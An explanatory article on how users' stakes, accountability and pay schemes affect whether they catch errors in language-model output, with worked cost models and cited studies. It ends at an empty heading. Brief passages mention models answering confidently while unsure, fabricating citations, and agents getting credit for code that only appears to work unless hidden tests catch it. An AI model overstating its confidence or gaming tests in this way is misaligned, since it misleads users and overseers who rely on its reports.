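# How users' incentives affect whether they catch errors in AI-generated output

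## What checking AI output involves and who pays for a missed error

A language model produces fluent text whether or not the text is correct, so anyone who uses one at work has to decide how carefully to check its output. Checking means comparing the output with a source, a test or one's own work to find errors. How much people check, and how many errors they catch, depends partly on their incentives: what they would lose from a mistake, the standards of their profession and whether they will be held responsible for the result. Some of the vocabulary for this problem comes from earlier research on people working with older automated aids.

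Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to advise a committee this afternoon on the dose of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys. She asks a language model for a draft and gets two well-written pages with twelve references. The ninth names a real cardiologist and a real journal, but it cites a trial that never took place, and the recommended dose is based on that trial. Content that a language model makes up and presents as fact is called a hallucination.

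### Four steps at which detection can fail

To catch the error, the pharmacist has to decide to check, look in the right place, recognise the error, and act on it.

Motivation can affect the decision to check more than any other step. Checking is worthwhile, roughly, when the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes, and a deadline makes that time harder to spare. Habit also affects the decision through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. In a commission error, the user acts on wrong advice from the aid, as the pharmacist would if she copied the dose into the hospital's guideline. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

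Omission errors often arise next, when the user chooses what to check. The draft holds twelve references and perhaps forty factual statements, more than the pharmacist can look up before the meeting. If the model adds a note that it is unsure of the third reference, she may look up that one and skip the ninth. With stronger motivation she would look up more of them, but she still wouldn't know which ones to choose, and the tone of the text is a poor guide. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure.

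Even a user who looks at the ninth reference may not recognise it as false. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that fabricated citations often combine real authors with titles that do not exist. A real study can also appear to be invented. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply references missing from biomedical texts. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. A user who followed the identifier would think the reference was invented, although a search for the title would find the study.

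Users can check a reference by looking it up in a catalogue, but recognising other errors takes knowledge that trying harder does not supply. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has helped inconsistently. That evidence concerns doctors' reasoning in general, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming every missed AI error on inattention.

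The user then has to act. The pharmacist may fail to find the trial and still leave the reference in, because she assumes she searched poorly or because removing it means rebuilding the recommendation an hour before the meeting. Incentives matter a good deal at this step, and so does authority, since a trainee who spots the problem may need a senior colleague to agree to a delay.

Motivation mainly affects whether users decide to check AI output and whether they are willing to act on an error they find. Looking in the right place also takes time and some idea of where models go wrong, and recognizing an error depends on skill and access to sources. A bonus may motivate someone to learn pharmacology over several months, but it won't give them that knowledge the same day or access to a paywalled journal article.

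An error is corrected only if the user completes all four steps, so the share of errors corrected is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users decide to check, 70% of those look in the right place, 60% of those recognise the error and 90% of those act. The share corrected is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 30%. If a large reward led every user to check but changed nothing else, the share would rise only to about 38%.

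### What different errors cost to find

An invented source takes little effort to find. The pharmacist can search for the title online or in a bibliographic index in a minute or two, and if nothing turns up, she has good reason to be suspicious. Similarly, code that calls a nonexistent function will usually fail when the programmer runs it.

A real source that the model has misdescribed takes longer to check, because someone has to read the source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own field in *HalluHard*, a test of hallucination in longer conversations. A model cited a real paper on a set of test questions and got the reference details right, but it said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. To see how well their automatic grading worked, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check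 ten model responses on research topics, which contained a little over 120 claims. This took around ten hours, or roughly five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. They still disagreed about whether the source supported the claim in about one case in thirteen.

An inference can be wrong even when every reference is real and accurately described. The pharmacist's draft might recommend a dose for people in their eighties based on a sound trial in middle-aged patients. No search exposes this error, so catching it takes someone who knows that age changes how the drug behaves.

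Most expensive of all is something that the draft leaves out, such as an interaction with a common antibiotic. There is nothing on the page to look up, and the pharmacist can find the gap only by doing a good part of the work again herself. (A gap in the draft is different from an omission error, which is the user's failure to notice a problem that the aid did not flag. The one can easily lead to the other.)

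This ordering matters more as models improve, because the errors that are easiest to catch may disappear first. Fan and colleagues compared models with and without web search on research questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had content that the cited source did not support. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, search cut faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A user of either system who checked only that each reference existed would miss most of the errors. Search does not always reduce faulty references, however. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations from 13 models, found that online search had no consistent effect on the share that were invalid.

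### How often models hallucinate

The error rate for references is still high when a model works from memory. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed, and asked for the missing reference without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Across all 26 models, the figure ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was correct about half the time. The most common error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

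Results differ on short factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it is not the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%, although only one in seven of the answers it gave was wrong.

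A model can therefore score well by often declining to answer. In September, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Declining also explains the lowest figure in the study by Topaz and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2% of its responses and declined just over half of the requests. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated, which is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to check.

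Error rates also differ greatly by task. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, were incorrect in real ChatGPT conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote deliberately difficult questions, on which their best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, also with search, had a rate of 15.8% in coding and 52.6% on research questions, though the coding rate is a share of whole responses and the research rate is a share of single claims. Rates vary by topic within a field, too. An earlier study described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that GPT-4o, an older model, fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

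Developers' own headline figures need some care. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the number had dropped to 2% and returned to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told her that the accompanying technical document did not even give the number of test items. The announcement also mentions a test of misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities. The 4.2% may refer to that test and have little to do with facts about the world.

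### Measuring whether users catch errors

The detection rate is the share of errors in AI output that the user notices. Calculating it requires knowing how many errors there are, and in everyday work nobody does. Experimenters therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes they add to the material on purpose.

Laboratory studies usually measure error detection by the override rate, the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects. This rate is easy to count because a participant either keeps an answer or changes it. It does not match detection exactly, since a participant may notice an error and let it stand, or reject a wrong answer on a hunch without identifying the error.

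Neither measure means much without a count of false alarms, the correct statements that the user wrongly rejects. If two people each check 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and each flags eight of the ten, both have a detection rate of 80%. But if one also flags four correct statements and the other flags 45, their false alarm rates are about 4% and 50%. The second person has caught many of the errors through general distrust. A penalty for missed errors, with no penalty for rejecting good work, can produce this result because it gives people a reason to reject more of everything.

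*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The paper surveys 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Because 20 of them used novices, the results may not carry over well to a pharmacist working in her own field.

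A low detection rate can have causes other than carelessness. A user may have read every reference but lacked the training to recognize a wrong inference, or may not have had access to the paper needed to check a claim. The user may also have correctly judged that an error in an internal note was not worth an hour's search. Overreliance means accepting AI output when checking it or working alone would have given a better result, so missing an error that no feasible check would have exposed need not count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis define it more simply as accepting incorrect advice. Their definition is easier to score, but it treats every missed error as overreliance, however hard the error was to find. To separate neglect from inability, an experimenter needs some record of what people did, such as whether they opened the source and how long they spent on it.

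### Who checks and who suffers

Three incentives affect the pharmacist. Her stakes are what she personally gains from a right result or loses from a wrong one, such as a bonus or her job. Professional standards are what her occupation expects of anyone who signs such a document. A professional body or a court may enforce them, as judges have done with lawyers who filed fake citations generated by a model. Accountability is her expectation that she will have to explain or justify her work to someone who can reward or punish her.

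Accountability takes two forms, which may affect behaviour differently. Under outcome accountability, the committee judges the pharmacist only on whether the dose proves right. Under process accountability, it judges how she did the work, for example whether she opened the twelve references. The distinction matters when errors are rare, because the dose will usually be right even if she opened none of them.

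AI can also make it unclear who is accountable for an error. According to Sánchez, an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for unassisted clinical reasoning, while accountability for AI decision support is spread across its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. Each of them can reasonably hope that another has checked the output.

These incentives may not match the harm an error causes. If the dose in the draft is wrong, a patient may bleed. The pharmacist saved an hour by not checking, and she may never hear of the injury unless someone traces it back to the ninth reference. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it, an externality. A pharmacist who weighs only her hour against her own likely loss will check less than the patient would want.

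The same gap existed before language models. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system showed shortfalls at UK Post Office branches. People in the organisation accepted the figures despite substantial evidence against them, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement.

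## When checking is worth the user's while

Whether the pharmacist gains by looking up a reference depends on four quantities. Checking pays her when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance the reference is wrong, q is the chance a check would find the error, L is the loss she would bear if the error went uncaught, and c is the value of what she gives up to check, mostly her time. The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking. The rule assumes that she cares only about average gains and losses and that she knows all four numbers. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the rule gives a baseline for judging what people actually do.

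### The price of one check

Suppose, for illustration, that opening a source and reading the relevant part costs the pharmacist $20 of her time, that one reference in a hundred is wrong, and that a check finds 95% of the errors. Each check then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.95 × L, where L is the loss from an uncaught error, so it pays only if L exceeds $20 ÷ 0.0095, or about $2,105. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, L must be ten times higher, about $21,050, to justify the same check.

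A penalty counts towards L only in proportion to how likely the user thinks they are to pay it, so even a large fine may not make checking worthwhile. For example, if one in five uncaught errors is discovered and p = 1%, the penalty must exceed about $10,500 to justify the check.

An error rate of 1% is also low for some uses. Topaz and colleagues found a rate of 21.3% for references from Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, the $20 check pays once L exceeds about $99, as it surely does for most professional documents.

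Users can also check more or less thoroughly. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for automated systems that also applies to people: a more thorough check is justified only if its extra cost is no more than the loss (L) times the chance of an error (p) times the extra share of errors it catches. Suppose a title search costs $2 and finds half of the errors, while reading the source costs another $18 and raises the share to 95%. At p = 1%, the search is worthwhile if L exceeds $400, but reading the source as well is worthwhile only if L exceeds $4,000. A user with $2,500 at stake should therefore only search for the title. If that user compared only the full $20 check with no check, they would read the source, because the full check is better than none when L exceeds about $2,105.

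Users who check only when it is worth the effort tend to catch the errors that are easy to find. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) classes checking whether code passes a specific test as easy, and checking whether it does everything its specification requires as hard. Such users will run the test but may never compare the code with the specification.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a user should keep checking. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. A minute of checking therefore has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If it is, the user should keep checking until the chance that an error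 remains has fallen to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do.

In both cases, the same 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Better AI saves this user time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the user stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how search works. With other patterns of search, the rate of missed errors changes as the model improves. He also calculates that, before stopping, a user would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold.

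### Accepting answers worse than one's own

Users can find some errors only by redoing the work, as with the drug interaction missing from the pharmacist's draft. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model a user who sees an AI answer and either accepts it or solves the task independently. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving the task takes effort λ whatever the result.

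| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve the task | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the user would be right working alone. Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average. Solving is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Setting the first to be at least as large as the second and rearranging gives the condition for accepting:

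P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate the AI can be than the user and still have its answer accepted. Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $30 and solving the task takes $4 of effort. The term is then 4 ÷ 40, or 10 percentage points, so a user who would be right 90% of the time accepts any answer with at least an 80% chance of being right. With stakes ten times larger, the term shrinks to one point, but it reaches zero only if solving the task takes no effort.

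Under the model's assumptions, this user knows both P_AI and P_H but finds that the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. The condition is the earlier rule in another form: solving the task is worthwhile when the gain in accuracy, P_H − P_AI, times what depends on the answer, γ + β, exceeds the effort, λ.

Holstein and colleagues call the gap a misalignment of incentives, and they tested a bonus meant to close it. But the user's effort matters too, so a gap is not in itself a fault. If γ and β covered everything that anyone stood to gain or lose from the answer, accepting a slightly worse one to save an hour could be the right decision for everyone. The gap becomes a problem when the user has less at stake than other people do. Holstein and colleagues are most concerned about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads keep λ high and pay may not reflect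 the value of independent judgement.

### Deciding what to hand over

Workers often decide whether to use AI before they decide how hard to check its output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models these decisions together. In the model, the worker gains from success, loses from failure and prefers less effort. A worker who finds an AI error redoes the task by hand. The employer has more to gain from success and more to lose from failure, but bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

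The worker's best choice is to do the task by hand, hand it over unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. Combining these options is never best in the basic model, because if handing over some of the work is worthwhile, handing over all of it is better. A small change in skill or in the quality of the AI can therefore make the worker switch abruptly from one option to another. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reports a similar jump in one version of its model, where users keep up full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut back sharply, and productivity falls.

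Better AI can produce worse work, as illustrative gains and losses from Huang and colleagues show. In arbitrary units, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65%. If the worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worth the effort, and the task takes 1.3 units of effort by hand, then working by hand is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1.3 = 3.2 to the worker. Unchecked AI output is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand.

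If the AI improves to 70%, unchecked output becomes worth 3.8, so the worker hands everything over and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The employer's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 6.2, even counting the effort saved. Workers who are good at finding errors avoid this loss because they delegate the task and check the output. For workers with intermediate checking skill, a modest improvement in that skill can make results worse, because they may start delegating before they can catch enough errors to do so safely.

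Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using 38 diagnostic cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, which cut the time by about a third. The AI alone matched them in 14. The clinician's two-case drop with AI help could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method rather than a test of the theory.

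### When someone else pays for the error

Suppose an uncaught error costs $5,000 in total, of which the user bears $1,000. With p at 1% and q at 95%, a check that takes $20 of the user's time prevents $47.50 of harm on average, so it is worth making overall. But the user's share of that benefit is only $9.50, so the user skips it. Over a thousand such citations, users save $20,000 worth of time and let through nine or ten errors that checks would have caught. Those errors cost about $47,500, of which $38,000 falls on other people. This is the same externality as in the pharmacist's case, and it arises even though no one in the example is lazy or misinformed.

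Open-source software has the same problem, which takes up reviewers' time. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes developers who submit AI-generated code changes without checking them. These developers work faster and raise their contribution counts, while reviewers, often volunteers, have to find the faults. Reviewers can shift some of this burden back to contributors. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers described giving patient feedback to contributors who explained and tested their changes, but auditing or rejecting submissions that looked like raw AI output. A contributor who expects such submissions to be rejected has a larger L and more reason to check.

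*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the argument to whole firms. A company that deploys AI will leave output unchecked when checking costs more than the company's own expected loss from failure, even if the total loss to society is much larger. In the model, each firm adds checking until the last dollar spent saves the firm a dollar. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm therefore stops when another dollar of checking would still save society five dollars. A firm's spending on checking approaches zero as its share of the harm does.

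Firms also have a reason to wait for others to do the checking. A company that checks AI output pays the full cost, but its competitors can use the resulting tools, precedents and knowledge about failures. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall furthest short where expert time is expensive and where mistakes take years to surface, since someone has to remain answerable for the output all that time. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini told Murray that the result is hidden risk that builds up like technical debt, the future repair work programmers create when they take shortcuts.

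This argument depends on an assumption about how much harm firms escape, and that amount will differ by industry and country. Private owners could also buy too much checking. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for safeguards such as hidden tests, which stop an AI agent from getting credit for code that only appears to work. If firms share no common risk, these owners buy slightly too much checking, and a small coordinated cut would make society better off. A common risk favours more checking, because checking then also makes losses less likely. The argument that owners check too little is strongest where harm falls on an outsider, such as a patient who never sees the pharmacist's draft.

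Concern for reputation can give sellers some reason to check AI output. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from language models and resell them to customers who cannot see how much the firm has checked. In their model, sellers do no checking if future business is worth nothing to them, but some checking is profitable if customers who receive a hallucination leave for good. Sellers also check more when more of their customers face high stakes. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore predict more thorough checking, at higher prices, in fields like law and medicine.

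That prediction depends on customers noticing errors. In the model, every hallucination is obvious to the customer as soon as it happens. But an invented trial behind a dosing guideline could go unnoticed for years, and the seller loses nothing from an error that nobody discovers.

### Several reviewers

Two reviewers catch more errors than one if both check. But each reviewer's check is worth less when the other is likely to have found the error already. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates shared responsibility with two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both pollute. Similarly, an error that either reviewer would have caught gets through only if both skip the check.

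Suppose each of two reviewers would lose $3,000 if an error got through, with the same 1% error rate, 95% detection rate and $20 cost of checking as before. For a reviewer working alone, checking saves $28.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the reviewer checks. If a colleague has definitely checked already, only one error in twenty remains, and a second check saves about $1.43. Each reviewer would therefore prefer that the other one check.

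If the two reviewers cannot coordinate, then in the stable outcome where both behave alike, each checks about 31% of the time. At that rate, the chance that the other misses an error is just high enough to make a check worth $20. Together they catch about 51% of errors, while one reviewer who knows nobody else will look catches 95%. With three reviewers, each checks about 17% of the time and the group catches about 41%.

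Splitting the blame makes checking even less worthwhile. If the two reviewers share a single $3,000 loss, each stands to lose $1,500, and a check is worth only $14.25 even to someone who is sure the other has skipped it, so neither checks. Making one person responsible for a particular reference avoids both problems, as long as that person's own loss is large enough.

People can leave work to an AI as they might leave it to a colleague. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) models team members who each choose how much effort to put in and whether to use AI. In the model, access to AI can lead them to make no effort at all, even when the AI contributes almost nothing.

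### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations assume that the user knows p, but in practice people have to guess it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can answer one question correctly and fail on a similar one. Users can't tell in advance which questions the model is likely to get wrong, so its average accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose that 90% of a model's references each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the other 10% each have a 9.1% chance. The average is 1%, and a user with $1,000 at stake who relies on that average will check nothing, although a $20 check on one of the risky references would save about $86 on average.

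Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes about 7 minutes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewer was a language model whose instructions set out the trade-off between checking and missing errors, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

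People may also misjudge p because the AI agrees with them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model users who treat the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on information they already have. A doctor who suspects a disease because of a test result, and then hears the same diagnosis from an AI that used that result, may count the result twice. This can make decisions worse than they would be without the AI, even though its advice contains useful information. Higher stakes would not correct this mistake, because the doctor already feels sure.

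Pride in one's work, by contrast, gives people a reason to check. Some people check because they would be ashamed to sign something false, even if no employer or court would punish them for it. The models could include this shame in L, but it may change with pay or the use of AI. Holstein and colleagues cite research on online workers showing that the effect of pay on effort depends on how interesting people find the task, and a separate study in which working with AI reduced people's intrinsic motivation. An AI tool could therefore lower L as well as p.

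Habit matters because working through the rule takes effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises research finding that people are often "cognitive misers", who prefer quick, intuitive judgements to careful analysis. Someone who has accepted two hundred good drafts may accept the next without considering whether it is riskier, and so may not respond to a higher penalty as the rule predicts, at least until something interrupts the routine.

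Fatigue changes both the share of errors a reviewer catches (q) and the cost of checking (c) over the course of a day. If tiredness lowers q from 95% to 50%, the loss needed to justify a $20 check at p = 1% rises from about $2,105 to $4,000. Huang and colleagues add a limit on the worker's time or mental effort to their model and find that it can make careful checking infeasible. Workers then check less or hand over more of the task, however much they would lose from a mistake.

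## Why paying for vigilance gets harder as AI improves

An employer who has more to lose from an error than the employee does can try paying for careful work. If the hospital could watch the pharmacist check each reference, it could pay her the $20 that a check costs her. But employers usually see only the finished document, and a checked draft looks much like an unchecked one, so they have to pay for results. When the AI is nearly always right, the results are usually good whether or not the employee checked, so they are weak evidence of effort.

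### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Suppose the hospital pays the pharmacist a bonus for every correct reference. Checking raises the chance that a reference is correct by only p × q, so the bonus must reach c ÷ (p × q), the same threshold as for a loss she bears herself. For a $20 check at an error rate of 1%, that is again $2,105. Because 99% of the references were correct before she checked them, the hospital pays the bonus on almost every one, spending over $2,100 for each $20 check.

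The pay needed to keep people vigilant therefore rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even when a person and an AI together would give the best results, a firm may respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

With the pharmacist's figures, the hospital can have reason to choose a worse AI. This example assumes that an uncaught error costs the hospital $5,000 and the pharmacist nothing. The table shows the hospital's average cost per reference, which is her extra pay plus the cost of uncaught errors, rounded to the nearest dollar.

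| AI error rate | Hospital sees and pays for each check | Hospital pays for accuracy | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 | $234 | $500 |
| 5% | $33 | $433 | $250 |
| 1% | $23 | $2,107 | $50 |

If the hospital can see the checks, better AI always saves it money. If it can pay only for accuracy, its cheapest option costs $234 with the 10% system and $250 with the 5% system, so it prefers the system that makes twice as many errors. The 1% system costs less than either, but only because the hospital stops paying for checks and lets every error through. A hospital that could find references by hand for $100 each would reject the first two systems and wait for the third.

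A hospital that can see whether AI output gets checked should keep paying for checks until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.42%. A hospital that can pay only for accuracy should stop at about 6.6%, so between those two rates it gets no checks even though they are still worth making.

Making checks cheaper narrows that range. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that making inspection faster or easier in any way will improve results. A tool that cut the cost of the pharmacist's check from $20 to $2 would lower the bonus from $2,105 to about $211.

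Paying for vigilance is also easier when mistakes are predictable, as Knowledge at Wharton notes. If both sides know which tenth of the references carries the 9.1% risk in the earlier example, the hospital can offer a bonus of about $231 for each of those alone, which averages about $23 per reference across the whole draft. Those references contain 91% of the errors.

### Incentive collapse

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) ask whether a cleverer payment scheme could avoid the problem. In their model, the AI's output is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and full effort catches them all. The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer cannot see e and makes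 a payment W, which cannot be negative and depends only on which of the worker's outputs are correct.

Yin and colleagues analyze linear pay, such as a fixed sum for each correct output, for a worker who cares only about average earnings. If the AI is wrong in a fraction p of cases, keeping the worker's effort above a given level requires average pay of at least C ÷ p, where C depends on that level. Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so the reward must grow in proportion to 1/p, and the worker collects it almost every time because the AI is usually right. They call this incentive collapse and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

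In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. A worker who earns R for each correct output chooses e to maximise R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2, which gives e = pR. The table shows the R needed to keep e at 0.5, so that the worker catches half of the errors.

| AI error rate | Reward R | Average pay per task | Worker's cost of effort per task | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.125 | 95 |
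| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.125 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.125 | 999,500 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, the pay needed to keep users vigilant rises about tenfold. Because there are also a tenth as many errors to catch, the cost per error caught rises about a hundredfold.

Randomly checking finished work doesn't reduce what the employer must pay for vigilance. If the employer tests one output in ten and pays only for those it finds correct, each reward must be ten times larger to provide the same incentive. The employer spends less time checking, but average pay stays the same.

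Yin and colleagues also consider any scheme in which pay rises with the number of correct outputs, including bonuses for a whole batch. They show that, for a worker who cares only about average earnings, pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), which grows much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, log(1/p) triples while 1/p rises a hundredfold. The result does not show that any scheme can reach this minimum.

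The proof also assumes that a single payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate and can rewrite the rule for each new model can pay less. At p = 1%, for example, it could offer a prize of about 82 if all of a worker's next 100 outputs are correct. In the simple case the worker again chooses e = 0.5 and wins about 61% of the time, so average pay is about 0.50 per task instead of 49.75. At p = 0.1%, a prize of about 824 for 1,000 correct outputs costs the same per task. But the employer has to find out whether every output was correct, which is what it wanted the worker to do. Workers who dislike risk would also want more money, since one missed error forfeits the whole prize.

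Employers can also avoid the theorems' limits by paying for corrections, because the theorems cover only pay based on whether the final output is right. An employer who keeps the AI's original draft can see what the worker changed. At p = 1%, a reward of 50 for each real error corrected gives e = 0.5, and the worker earns it about once in 200 tasks, an average of 0.25 per task. At p = 0.1%, the reward must be 500 to keep e at 0.5, and the worker earns it about once in 2,000 tasks, so the average is still 0.25. But the worker may go months without earning anything for careful work, and a risk-averse worker will value a rare large payment at less than its average.

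### Planting errors on purpose

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose adding errors at a rate the employer chooses. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and it pays a bonus b if the worker submits the right answer. The worker cannot tell in advance which outputs have been replaced. In the simple case, effort is then e = ρb, which does not depend on p.

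If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each one the worker corrects, e is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task, however often the AI itself is wrong. Planting errors in 1% of tasks with a bonus of 50 has the same effect at the same average cost. The bonus has to depend on giving the right answer, because a worker paid just for flagging tasks could flag all of them.

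The employer has to create each planted error, know the correct answer and remove any error the worker misses before someone relies on it. Yin and colleagues suggest that an employer who can't alter the AI's output could add tasks on which the AI is known to fail, although this changes the mix of work. They also tested a scheme that combines planted errors with a choice of which items to send to people. For the same statistical precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. The workers in these tests were simulated and behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the savings don't show how people would respond.

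Planted errors stop working if workers can recognise them, because workers will then check only those and accept the rest. The best evidence comes from crowdsourcing platforms, where many people do small paid tasks and employers mix in "gold questions" with known answers. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets a group of workers pool information to identify the gold questions. It exploits the limited number of gold questions, and it still worked when employers randomised the questions or generated them automatically. Checco and colleagues, in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, report that the most common countermeasures fail in practice.

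Checco and colleagues found that, contrary to what the theory would predict, workers using the plug-in spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. It's unclear whether this would last once workers had learned to trust the plug-in.

Planted errors may not always need to be secret, either. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes a test in which people drew boxes around objects in images. Of the standard quality-control methods tried, only visible gold questions with regular feedback on accuracy improved the work. These workers were labelling images rather than checking an AI's output, but the result suggests that planted errors can help by showing people how accurate they are, as well as by putting their pay at risk.

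A more serious difficulty is making planted errors resemble the ones that matter. If every planted error in the pharmacist's drafts is an invented reference, she will learn to check that the titles exist and may never read a source. Errors of inference are much harder to write and take an expert to mark, so employers have a reason to prefer clear-cut cases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which concerns people who rate language models' answers, selects questions whose correct answers are highly certain. That makes the marking reliable but may leave out the close calls where care matters most.

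Planted errors could also give people practice that reliable AI takes away. Under a model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), radiologists would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive AI input to keep their unaided skill.

### What penalties change

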